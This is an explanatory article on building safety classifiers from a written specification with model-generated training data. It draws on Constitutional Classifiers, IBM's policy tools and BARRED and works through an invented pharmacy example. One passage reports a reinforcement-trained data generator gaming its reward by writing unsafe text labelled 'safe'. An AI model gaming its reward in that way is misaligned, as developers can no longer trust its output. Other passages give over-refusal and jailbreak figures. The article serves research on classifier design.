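# Retraining Classifiers on AI-Generated Data from One Specification, and How Its Errors Spread

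## What a specification-driven training pipeline is

A specification-driven training pipeline builds a classifier from a written document, called the specification, that defines which content belongs to which class. A language model uses the specification to write thousands of examples of each class, and another model, often a smaller one, learns from them to tell the classes apart. Examples written by a model instead of people are called synthetic data. Companies use such classifiers mostly to check each message or answer in a chat assistant and block the ones their rules forbid. When the rules change, developers edit the specification, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

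*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the fullest published accounts of the method. Anthropic wrote a specification, which it called a constitution, of what users may and may not learn about chemical weapons from its assistant Claude. It then trained two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's answers, largely on text that a language model had written from the constitution. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

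### Classifiers, labels and thresholds

A classifier assigns each input a class, here "flag" or "allow". It learns from examples already labeled with the class they should get, and training adjusts the model until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. If every training question about bleach is labeled "flag", the trained classifier will tend to flag questions about bleach, even if nobody intended it to.

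Most classifiers return a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which an input is flagged. In a made-up example, a guard receives 1,000 harmless questions and 10 forbidden ones. With the threshold at 0.5, it might flag 9 of the forbidden questions and 40 of the harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.9, it might flag only 6 forbidden questions and 5 harmless ones. The higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged, from 4% to 0.5%, but it raises the number of missed forbidden questions, or false negatives, from one to four. Because harmless questions are so much more common, a false-positive rate of only 4% means that 40 of the 49 flags at the lower threshold are wrong.

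Sharma and colleagues prioritized catching attacks when they designed their early prototype and set its thresholds, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rate also depends heavily on which questions are tested. The later classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions.

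### Where the method came from, and why developers use it

Anthropic used to pay contractors to compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic, explains that this work exposed people to disturbing text and scaled badly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgments about harm with a model's judgments based on about ten written principles. The model compared two answers using one principle, and its choices became training labels for a second model. People still judged helpfulness. The method trained an assistant rather than a guard, but its harm labels already came from a model reading a document.

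The following year, OpenAI applied the idea to content moderation. In *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples by hand. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers, and the experts study the disagreements, clarify the policy's wording and repeat the process. GPT-4's labels can then be used to train a much smaller classifier. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?*, OpenAI found that the technique performed better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. That finding applies to GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

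With Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025, the model wrote the examples as well. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts built to trick a model past its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. A week-long public challenge with 339 participants then found one jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the synthetic data but changed how exchanges are screened. A check on Claude's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier that reads question and answer together. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

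The most obvious advantage is that it takes less human labour. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues add that nobody can read that many labels and work out what they jointly teach, but anyone can read ten principles. Some training data is also hard to find. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, an IBM project, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) looked for public training data and found a data set with fewer than ten examples on child safety. They had even more trouble finding data on how an assistant should talk about its owner's competitors. Other data is plentiful but wears down the people who have to read it.

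Working from a specification is also faster, and OpenAI said it cut the time needed from months to hours. A more recent case suggests that getting the document right takes longer than editing it. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

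### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant and wants a guard for it. The pharmacy and its rules are invented. The specification has two lines:

- **R1.** Flag any request for a dose for a particular person.
- **R2.** Allow any question that the package leaflet answers.

Both rules look sensible, but they can contradict each other by assigning the same question to different classes. R1 keeps the assistant from prescribing, and R2 keeps it from refusing to repeat information printed in the package leaflet. If a parent asks, "How much paracetamol can I give my six-year-old?", R1 applies because the parent wants a dose for a particular person, and R2 applies because the leaflet lists children's doses by age.

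Another customer asks how much to give a dog. The leaflet doesn't mention dogs, and a dog is not a person on the usual reading, so there is a gap where no rule covers the question. Wording can also be ambiguous, so that careful readers apply it differently. If someone asks about "a boy of six who weighs 20 kilos", one reader will think this means a particular person and another will think it means a type of patient.

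Suppose the pharmacists who wrote the rules would choose "allow" for the parent's question, because the answer is on the leaflet, and "flag" for the question about the dog, because a vet should decide. An example's intended label is the class that the specification's authors would choose if they considered the example. Its written label is the class it gets when somebody applies the specification as worded. The parent's question has two written labels, while the question about the dog has none. A labelling program that must return "flag" or "allow" will still return one of them in both cases, and the entries in the data set will look like any others.

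A written label can be definite and still differ from the intended one. If a student asks how much morphine Sigmund Freud's doctor gave him in 1939, the question is literally a request for a dose for a particular person, so the written label under R1 is "flag". The specification has no contradiction or gap here, but hardly any pharmacist would want the question blocked.

### From the document to the classifier

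The pipeline of Sharma and colleagues starts from a constitution that lists harmful and harmless topics. The harmful topics include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless ones include the chemistry of cooking and the uses of common medicines, but also making a fake ID and planning an assassination, because this classifier is meant only for chemical weapons and should leave other crimes to other safeguards. "Harmless" in the training data therefore means harmless under this constitution, which can be very different from the word's usual meaning.

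Next, a generator, the model that writes the examples, produces queries and answers for every category. Sharma and colleagues used a language model without the usual training to refuse, since an ordinary assistant would decline to write half the data. It still produced some refusals, which another model filtered out. The team then augmented the data, making new examples from existing ones while keeping their labels. They translated the examples, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless text from outside contractors. For the pharmacy, the generator would write one set of questions for R1 and another for R2, and both would include questions from worried parents of six-year-olds.

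Training is the most ordinary step. The developers continue training an existing language model on the labelled examples until it predicts the labels well, then set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two guards and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. They measured these on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals. On WildChat conversations of more than one turn, for instance, the guards could raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point.

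Test results are then used to revise the constitution. In preliminary experiments, the team looked for harmless topics that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless half of the constitution, generated new examples from the revised text, and retrained. This lowered the false positives.

### Four places where the document enters

A specification can shape the classifier at four points: what the generator writes, which label each example gets, which examples a filter discards, and what the test set contains. IBM's tools can tie these closely together through one file. In the pipeline of Baracaldo and colleagues, a policy file lists what a reply may and may not contain. A template turns the file into instructions for a model, which writes questions meant to provoke a violation. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, discards the questions it does not rate unsafe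 under the policy. The list of permitted content guides the model-written answers, which Guardian also filters. The same file can also supply compliance tests before release and checks on live traffic.

The arrangement keeps every stage consistent, which is a large part of its appeal, but a mistake in the file can skew all the stages in the same direction. If the pharmacy's labeller settles every clash between the rules in favour of R1, the parents' questions go into the training data as "flag". A filter that removes mislabelled examples by checking them against the specification keeps these, because their labels agree with R1. The test questions come from the same document and labeller, so the parents' questions among them are labelled "flag" too. The finished classifier turns parents away and scores close to 100%. The score accurately measures how well the classifier reproduces the written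 labels, but it gives no information about how well it matches the intended ones.

A real pipeline's exposure to errors in its specification depends on where outside evidence enters. In most designs, the labels provide little outside evidence, even when code assigns them. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a program sets the labels from a structured description before any text exists, which rules out careless labelling but not a wrong description. Sharma and colleagues used real conversations to set the threshold and in testing, where an overbroad rule would show up as refused users. There were fewer ways to discover a dangerous topic missing from the harmful half, because their human attackers and their automated attacks each worked from a list of ten chosen questions.

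*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compares scores on synthetic and human-curated tests. It generated examples from a single task description and had a panel of model judges debate each label. The synthetic test set was made by a similar procedure, and a person verified every item. On a task about health regulations, the best model got 99% right on the synthetic test and 89% on the human-curated one. The synthetic score was higher in three of the four tasks. The synthetic questions were probably just easier, because GPT-4.1, which had no training on the synthetic data, also dropped from 97% to 85% on the same health tests. The gap therefore need not reflect any error in the task descriptions. Still, a developer who had only the synthetic health test would have expected a 1% error rate, compared with the 11% found on the human-curated test.

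*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan, generated forbidden training examples from a written definition of each guardrail, but tested only on real queries that people had labelled. Its guardrail against off-topic questions was correct on 76% of a test set of 154 acceptable and 46 unacceptable queries, while a program that allowed everything would have scored 77%. The trained guardrail did catch some violations, and it beat GPT-5.2 on a measure that weights both classes equally. Even with real queries, a test set is not independent of the definition if annotators use that definition to decide the labels, because any mistake in it will carry over into their answers.

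## Writing a specification that can generate labels

The pharmacy's two rules might be enough for an experienced pharmacist, who would fill in the gaps from training and common sense. A generator writing thousands of questions from them will also fill in the gaps, but in ways nobody chose. A specification used to generate labels therefore needs a definition of its subject, a list of what to flag (the inclusions), a list of what to allow despite looking similar (the exclusions), some borderline examples, and a rule for which provision wins when two apply.

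The standard policy format in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) includes all of these except the precedence rule. CoPE is a small language model for content moderation that takes a written policy and a piece of text, and returns a 0 or a 1 for whether the text complies. To train it, the team needed policies under which every text had one right answer, so they set strict limits on how a policy could be written. CoPE was trained to follow many policies, while a classifier learns only one, but any pipeline that takes its labels from a document needs that document to give one right answer for each text.

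### Definitions, exceptions and precedence

Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast two hate speech policies. One prohibits "offensive content about protected groups", which readers can only apply by using their own sense of what is offensive. The other prohibits calls for violence against members of listed groups, and defines violence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model that classifies text under whatever policy a developer supplies. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) similarly recommends that policies include definitions, criteria for both classes and four to six short examples near the boundary, and it warns against words like "generally" and "usually".

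A category's name should also fit its definition, because some models rely more on the name. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested small models that choose between options, each with a short name and a written definition. Deleting every definition left one model's accuracy at about 85%. On a test where only the definitions contained the rule, replacing the meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Changing the names did not affect another model, because its software never included them in the input.

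A large generator may well follow definitions more closely, but the problem is easy to imagine with the chemical-weapons constitution, whose "harmless" half includes serious crimes. In a related result, Sharma and colleagues got worse classifiers when they started from a version of Claude that already had safety training than when they started from the base model. They suspect that the earlier training had led the model to classify more content as harmful than the constitution does.

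OpenAI tells developers to state which policy wins when rules conflict. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested one way to do this. They left an official policy unchanged and had a model add about ten detailed rules, based on the mistakes another model made with the policy alone. Within each section of the policy, exceptions come before violations, and every rule states when it does not apply. In their rules for unfair contract terms, for instance, a clause is compliant if it lets customers close their own accounts, unless it also caps the company's liability.

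On 500 social media posts, a flat list of rules corrected 89 of the original mistakes but caused 96 new ones, while the ordered version corrected 79 and caused 37. The order alone doesn't explain the difference, because the flat rules also had no stated limits and nobody had checked them against posts that the policy already handled correctly. A third version had no two-tier order, but a model repeatedly rewrote the whole list after seeing such posts. It corrected 68 mistakes and caused 27, for an accuracy of 68.4%, against 68.6% for the ordered version. Checking new rules against cases that already work probably matters at least as much as putting exceptions first. The order is still useful for generating labels, because it gives people one answer to look up when rules conflict.

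With these parts, the pharmacy's specification might look like this, with the first rule that fits deciding the label:

- **Definition.** A dose question asks how much of a medicine to take or give, how often, or for how long.
- **Rule 1.** Allow dose questions that the attached table of leaflet doses answers by age or weight. This does not apply if the question mentions pregnancy, another medicine or a dose already taken.
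- **Rule 2.** Allow questions about doses in history or fiction.
- **Rule 3.** Flag every other dose question, including those about animals.
- **Rule 4.** Allow everything else.
- **Borderline examples.** "How much paracetamol can I give my six-year-old?" is allowed. "She had some an hour ago, can she have more?" is flagged.

Under the revised specification, the parent gets an answer, the dog's owner doesn't, and the student can ask about Freud. The specification no longer uses the phrase "a particular person", so nobody has to decide whether that phrase applies to a question about a six-year-old boy who weighs 20 kilos.

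### Policies that two readers apply alike

Chakrabarti and colleagues allowed only two classes per policy so that they could compare labels across policies. They also avoided criteria that depend on outside information or someone's state of mind, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The pharmacy's original R2 breaks this rule because readers can't tell whether the leaflet answers a question unless they have the leaflet, and a generator without it would have to guess its contents. The longer version therefore comes with a table.

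Their test of a good policy is whether people who read it independently give the same texts the same labels. They set the bar at an F1 score of at least 0.9. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that should be flagged, with recall, the share of items that should be flagged that actually are. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When two people label the same items, neither is necessarily right, so one of them serves as the reference. F1 is the same whichever one is chosen, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall. Suppose two pharmacists label 200 questions. Both flag 45, each flags 5 that the other allows, and both allow the remaining 145. Precision and recall are both 45/50, so F1 is 0.9, and the pharmacists agree on 95% of the questions. If both had flagged only 5 of the same questions, and each had still flagged 5 that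 the other allowed, they would still agree on 95%, but F1 would be 0.5.

F1 ignores the questions that both readers allow, so a team can't raise it by adding easy harmless ones. Adding blatant violations can raise it, so the score means little unless the sample has plenty of borderline cases. An F1 of 0.9 also allows more disagreement than it seems to. In the example with that score, the pharmacists disagree on 10 of the 55 questions that at least one of them flagged, or 18%.

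Chakrabarti and colleagues' scores above 0.9 compare an AI tool's labels under two wordings of the same policy, which they call Binocular Labeling. They report no human agreement scores for their own policies. The human criterion is a sensible standard, but they don't show how often real policies meet it.

The choice of readers also matters. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) likewise treats ambiguity as disagreement over concrete cases, but specifically among diverse stakeholders. Two pharmacists from the same chain might agree because they had the same training, even if the wording is poor.

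People can also agree on a bad rule. For example, almost any two readers would flag the question about Freud under the original R1. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept this because whether a policy was wise didn't affect their training method, but it matters a great deal to a pharmacy.

### The case for judgement

These limits exclude a lot of what moderators do. Misinformation depends on whether a claim is true, and fraud and harassment often depend on someone's intent or the relationship between two people. Harassment was also CoPE's weakest subject, with an F1 of 0.73 against the harassment labels, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on the team's own tests for hate speech, toxicity, sexual content and self-harm. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the data or the subject caused the lower score.

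A judgement-based policy states a purpose and leaves the reader to apply it. The pharmacy could write, "Flag a question if a careful pharmacist would want to know more before answering." This sentence handles the dog, Freud and the child who had a dose an hour ago even if nobody foresaw them, which exact rules can't do. OpenAI similarly says that automated rules such as keyword filters struggle with satire and coded language, and suggests passing those cases to a model that can interpret a written policy.

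Large platforms have nevertheless moved towards exact rules. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, because thousands of people have to make consistent decisions and careful review is only feasible for a tiny share of posts. The rules then multiply as their writers try to cover every nuance. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined which of a policy's 177 rules two models cited for their decisions. Each model never cited about half of the rules, and neither cited 40% of them. A model won't necessarily use every rule in a long list, though some of the uncited rules may just cover rare content.

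Cutting the list can also make classification less accurate. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that drafts detailed rules from material on the web. The rules helped most with visually nuanced categories, such as exploitative content, where they covered edge cases that a short specification missed. Summarizing the rules lowered F1 by one or two points on financial claims and misrepresentation, perhaps because the summary dropped rare qualifiers. OpenAI's early tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with a specification of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, although it can handle about 10,000 tokens. Length should matter less for generating data, because a generator can work through a long specification one section at a time.

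For a pipeline like the pharmacy's, I would lean on exact rules.

The model's judgement replaces the pharmacist's every time it assigns a label, and the labels alone don't show how the model interpreted what a careful pharmacist would want. The sentence about purpose is still worth including to guide people who revise the rules. When the rules can't determine a label, OpenAI recommends sending the case to a person.

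### Why the harmless side has to be written down

A list of forbidden topics doesn't specify where the boundary between forbidden and harmless questions is. Forbidden questions about chemical weapons are technical, involve chemistry, and ask how to do something dangerous. If the harmless examples are all everyday conversation, a classifier can learn to flag anything technical, anything about chemistry, or anything dangerous, and each of these rules fits the training data about as well as the intended one.

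Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of the constitution's harmless categories by retraining the classifier without the synthetic data generated from them, while keeping a fixed pool of other benign examples. Robustness, the share of jailbreak attempts the classifier catches while its false positives stay within a limit, was over 40% higher with the synthetic harmless data.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks because it lets developers lower the threshold for flagging. Suppose a classifier gives many ordinary chemistry questions a score of 0.8. To avoid flagging them, the developers have to set the threshold above 0.8, and a disguised attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry brings the ordinary questions down to 0.2, the developers can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attack. These numbers are invented, but Sharma and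 colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their result.

They then divided the harmless categories into harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, and removed one group at a time. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks answers, but the most important group differed between the two classifiers. A plausible reason is that each group rules out a different shortcut. Harmless chemistry would teach a classifier not to flag text just because it involves chemistry, and the harmful topics would teach it not to flag text just because it involves wrongdoing.

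The pharmacy would need similar variety, such as questions about side effects, opening hours and, if other safeguards deal with fraud, refund fraud. But examples near the boundary help only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues left out data from their automated attack generator because its supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise.

### A policy format that others can reuse

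IBM's Granite.Trust Policy Tools store each policy in YAML, a plain-text format made of named fields. One file covers a group of related risks. Each risk has a name, a number and a description, along with the lists of permitted and forbidden content. In a shortened form, one of the pharmacy's entries could be:

```yaml
risk: child_dose_after_earlier_dose
description: Requests for a further dose for a child
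short_reply_type: POLITE_REDIRECT
exception: REPEAT_DOSE_EXCEPTION
policy:
  reply_cannot_contain:
    - A dose or a maximum dose
  reply_may_contain:
    - Advice to speak to a pharmacist
    - General information about reading the leaflet
```

The reply type determines how the assistant should respond, for example by refusing, adding a disclaimer or transferring the user to a person. An "exception" here, as in programming, is a code that alerts other software to a violation, not an exclusion from a rule.

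Baracaldo and colleagues use two alcohol policies for a travel assistant to show how the format adapts to different places. The first covers minors in places where adults may drink. It forbids explaining how to get around age checks but permits stating the legal drinking age and describing alcohol's effects on developing bodies. The second, for places where alcohol is banned, forbids any information about alcoholic drinks but permits suggesting alternatives. Both policies use the same fields, so another organization can compare them, copy one and change a few lines.

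Version numbers help a team trace a data set back to the definitions behind it, which IBM needed to do for an audit. The format's own version field refers to the schema, so a team has to track changes to the wording separately. IBM's testers did this with numbered folders.

There were few testers, but they included the lawyers and technical staff who would do this work. In one trial, five people discussed 102 rough policies and a sixth decided which to approve. Merging duplicates and regrouping risks reduced the policies to 80. In another trial, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch and copied the file into Word to edit it. Both groups found the format easy to understand but largely ignored the fields for versions, exceptions and reply types, which Baracaldo and colleagues think developers can add later.

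Unlike the specification described above, the format has no field for borderline examples or precedence. Example questions go into the data generator separately, and another tool looks for conflicts between policies. Some descriptions also depend on facts outside the text being classified. For example, the alcohol policy covers requests "from or about minors", but a question about beer rarely includes the writer's age.

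### Choosing between a list, a prose policy and a record

A list of categories, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, is the quickest specification to write and extend. Each entry gives the generator a topic, and adding a topic takes only one more line. But a list alone doesn't specify how to label a question that fits two categories, and it relies heavily on the category names.

A prose specification can include definitions, limits and an order of precedence, and lawyers and moderators can debate its wording without learning a new format. Prose is also easy to share. For example, OpenAI has published teen safety policies as prompts that developers can use directly or adapt. Prose is usually the best starting point for a contested boundary like the pharmacy's, although a person or a model still has to interpret it for every example.

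A structured record removes that step. In *Narrow Decision Models*, each record holds facts about a legal document, such as the type of act, the deadline and any sanction, and code sets the labels from those facts. The same record always gets the same labels, and a program can search for combinations of facts that no rule covers. This only works if the relevant facts fit into fields. The pharmacy could record a child's age, the medicine and the time of the last dose, but would struggle to list everything that might worry a pharmacist. Granite's format is between prose and a record, because software can find each field, but the fields contain sentences that a person or a model has to interpret.

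## Generating the examples and assigning the labels

Every training example consists of a text and a label, which a pipeline can produce in three ways. The developers can choose a label and have a model write a text to fit it. They can take existing text and have a model label it under the specification. Or a program can invent the facts of a case and determine the label from them before the text is written.

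The pharmacy could use any of these for Rule 1, which allows a question about a child's dose if the leaflet table answers it and the question mentions no earlier dose. If the pharmacy works label-first, it asks a generator for a question that Rule 1 allows and stores the result as "allow". The generator might add, for realism, that the child had a dose an hour ago. The question should then be labeled "flag", but nothing in the data file marks the error.

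In the text-first approach, the pharmacy takes questions from its chat logs and has a model label each one using the specification. The wording is realistic because customers wrote the questions, but every label depends on how the model interprets the rules.

In the record-first approach, a program draws a medicine, an age and an earlier dose, such as paracetamol for a six-year-old who had a dose one hour ago. Code applies Rule 1 to the record and returns "flag", and a model or a template turns the record into a question. The label requires no interpretation, but the question still has to mention the earlier dose, because any reader would allow the question without it.

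### Writing text to fit a label

Sharma and colleagues chose each label before generating the text. Their generator wrote queries for every category in the chemical-weapons constitution, so a query's class followed from its category. It then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each query. A classifier trained on both kinds of answer to the same query can't do well just by recognising the topic.

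If the generator's refusals stay in the data labeled as "harmful" answers, the classifier learns to flag harmless replies like "I can't help with that". Sharma and colleagues call removing these refusals crucial and recommend removing off-topic text as well, though they say they haven't tested all their practical tips in controlled experiments.

To augment the data, the team also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation) and combined several changes in one example. Adding more kinds of change generally improved the classifiers. Keeping the original label is safe only if the rewording does not change the facts that determine it.

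A paraphrase isn't guaranteed to keep the original query's label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, Apple, 2025) used models to paraphrase users' queries in several ways, including changing the tense. Most queries keep the same label when the tense changes. But "How much paracetamol should I give my six-year-old?" is an "allow" at the pharmacy, while "How much paracetamol should I have given my six-year-old?" suggests that the child has already had some. Rule 1 requires the second question to be flagged, but an augmentation program would still store it as "allow".

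The last part of the training data was a pool of ordinary harmless text, which for the early prototype came from data sets built for comparing an assistant's answers. The pool doesn't depend on the constitution's categories, so it gives the classifier some examples of what people write when they aren't illustrating a rule.

### Training on the labelled text

Sharma and colleagues trained the two classifiers differently. The classifier for users' messages receives a description of the task followed by the conversation, and learns to predict the words that state the correct verdict. This is close to what a language model already does, and it worked better than adding a separate scoring layer.

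The classifier for Claude's answers has a harder job, because it must stop a harmful answer while Claude is still writing it. It therefore gives a score after every token, a word or part of a word. Its training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × (text-prediction loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

The sum runs over every token t of the answer. The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ when y is 1 and −log(1 − pₜ) when y is 0, so it is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The first term helps preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets how much that term counts.

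Each label describes a whole answer, but training applies it at every token. "Certainly, here is an overview" is therefore labeled harmful when it opens a harmful answer and harmless when it opens a recipe. At that point the classifier can only estimate how often such openings lead to harmful answers, and its score should become more decisive as the answer goes on.

The system can't restart an answer after stopping it. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually changed the estimate during training from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. Training then penalizes the classifier for even a single early spike if the answer turns out to be harmless. They kept a scoring layer for this classifier even though it was somewhat less accurate than predicting a verdict in words, because it made token-by-token checking simpler.

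### The model the classifier starts from

The weaker results from a safety-trained starting model suggest that the training data isn't the only thing that determines what a classifier treats as harmful. In the same experiment, with the same data and settings, Sharma and colleagues also tried a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was further trained to be helpful even when a request was harmful. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, did better than the other two on both messages and answers.

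Sharma and colleagues give the example of a safety-trained model that may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas this constitution covers explosives only where they involve chemical weapons. The new data must first correct what the model learned earlier. This explanation fits the helpful-only version less well, because its training had pushed it towards answering such questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest similar reasons for its weaker result, but any training as an assistant may also make a model less adaptable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

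A base model is a sensible default when the specification defines harm in an unusual way. Using one probably matters less for a rule that has little to do with harm. The best-performing classifiers in BARRED started from GPT-4.1-nano, a commercial assistant model, and one of their tasks was to detect when a customer had repeated the same message three times. Safety training is unlikely to have much effect on how a model judges that.

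### What a generator writes when asked for "unsafe" text

A generator also has prior training, and Baracaldo and colleagues found that simply asking a model for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects that training, whatever the policy says. Asked for unsafe pharmacy questions, a model would probably write about overdoses and forged prescriptions. It might never produce a tired parent's question about a second dose of paracetamol, which is the case the pharmacy most needs.

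That is why IBM's generator works from the policy file. Its instructions also include a few example questions to show the kind of text wanted, with new ones picked at random each round. The generator removes questions that overlap too closely with the examples or with earlier output, and runs until it has enough.

Baracaldo and colleagues compared this with an earlier version that didn't use the policy. For some risks, the open models they used had trouble writing malicious questions, and the earlier version filled the data set with safe ones without warning. With the policy, the team noticed the problem sooner and dealt with it by showing the generator more examples. They give no figures for the comparison, but the failure is plausible, because a model that can't or won't write a violation usually writes something milder. A label-first pipeline still labels the milder text "flag", so a classifier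 trained on it will refuse too much.

Granite Guardian's check against the policy also removed questions that sounded malicious but were benign. This suits IBM's purpose of collecting questions that provoke violations and pairing them with good replies. Someone training a classifier might want to keep the benign questions, check them and relabel them "allow", since a classifier needs harmless examples near the boundary.

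Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can, like refusal, make a generator depart from its labels. Ilin and colleagues used it to train a generator to write difficult examples for their classifier, and based the reward only on the classifier's error. The easiest way to increase that error is to write unsafe text under the label "safe", and the generator soon learned to do this, as well as the reverse. The team found out when they read the generated data to see why their scores had not improved.

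Licensing may also rule out the best available model for writing the examples, because many models' licences forbid using their output to train other models.

### BARRED: checking the text against its label

Sharma and colleagues left out generated "benign" examples that came too close to the boundary, but BARRED deliberately generates boundary cases, and most of the effort goes into checking them. Mazza and Levi, who wrote the paper, both work for Plurai, a guardrail company, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

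The algorithm needs a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, between 10 and 30 in their experiments. One of their tasks has the rule that a customer service agent must never disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees. For a task like this, the steps are:

1. A model lists the dimensions of the task, meaning the ways in which inputs can differ that affect the label. Whom the coordinates belong to could be one of them. A filter removes dimensions that are too similar.
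2. For each dimension, the model lists many possible values and estimates how likely each one is. Asking for the whole range produces less typical values than asking for one example at a time.
3. A program picks a dimension, one of its values and a label, all at random. Each label is equally likely, which keeps the classes roughly balanced.
4. The generator writes an example that fits the value and the label but is hard to classify, and gives its reasons for the label.
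5. An "advocate" model argues for the chosen label and never changes its position. Two judges assess the example, one leniently and one strictly. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other arguments and decide again. The example passes if both judges agree with the chosen label in the same round.
6. If the example fails, the generator receives the judges' objections and rewrites the text, keeping the same value and label. After a fixed number of failures, the program discards the example.

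In one run, the program chose the label "not disclosed" and a value saying that the coordinates had no link to individual staff. The conversation was supposed to show the agent keeping the rule, but the generator wrote one in which the agent gave out the exact positions of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label in both rounds, and the generator tried again. In the new version, the agent declined to locate the technicians and gave the coordinates of two service centres instead. Without the check, the first conversation would have trained the classifier to label the sharing of employees' positions as "not disclosed".

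The correction always changes the text, never the label. The first conversation was a good example of a violation, so a different pipeline could have kept and relabelled it. Rewriting keeps the classes balanced and preserves the unusual value, but it takes more calls to the model.

Mazza and Levi measured the value of the debate by training classifiers without it. In one comparison they used the generated examples unchecked, and in the other a single model criticised and revised its own examples, a method called self-refinement. The classifiers' accuracy was:

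| Check on the generated examples | Human-curated test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| Self-refinement | 53% | 65% |

Guessing would get 50% on a balanced test, so the classifier learned almost nothing about the human-curated cases from the unchecked examples. Self-refinement did no better. Mazza and Levi think a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgement, which would explain why more reflection didn't help.

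The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the debate itself is necessary. The comparison had no version in which two judges labelled each example without an advocate or a second round, and this simpler check might have caught most of the same errors. The results are also for a single, unnamed task. The researchers' records of 1,350 debates on another task, about whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions, suggest that discussion matters in a minority of cases. In more than 30% of these debates, the judges didn't immediately agree with the label, but that figure includes debates where both judges rejected the label from the start and no persuasion was needed.

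GPT-5-mini played every part, from generator to judge, so a misreading that it makes consistently would pass unopposed.

### Labelling text that already exists

Developers who label real text don't have to worry about whether a generator followed its instructions. *Narrow Decision Models*, from the Brazilian software company Softplan, includes a large example of this approach. A language model already in production had sorted about 840,000 documents from court files into 28 types, such as appeals and judgments. The Softplan team trained a much smaller model on these labels, and it agreed with the production model on 91.2% of 9,092 held-out documents.

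They call this agreement rather than accuracy. If the production model mistakes a certain kind of appeal for a petition, the small model scores higher for making the same mistake. The figure could be close to the true accuracy or well above it, and labelling more documents with the production model wouldn't show which.

Real collections are also unbalanced. The production model had marked 87% of the documents as unknown, mostly because they fell outside the 28 types, and the team left those out of training. From the rest they drew 32,000 examples, balanced across the types so that the common ones wouldn't dominate. A simple model based on word frequencies scored within a point of the small model overall, but it did far worse on the eleven rarest types, where its average F1 was 0.37, compared with 0.75 for the small model.

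The rare class is usually the one that matters for a safety classifier. A pharmacy's logs might contain thousands of questions about opening hours and hardly any from someone who has mixed two medicines. A pipeline can use real text for the common cases and generated text for the rare ones, but then a text's label may be predictable from its source. If customers wrote all the "allow" examples and a model wrote all the "flag" ones, the classifier can score well by learning to recognise the model's style.

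### Computing the label from a record

*Narrow Decision Models* gets most of its training data from records that a program fills with invented facts about a court communication. Rules assign labels based on these facts. For urgency, for instance, an injunction against the receiving institution means at least level 3, and a deadline in hours means level 4. The program then assembles a text from templates and stock phrases.

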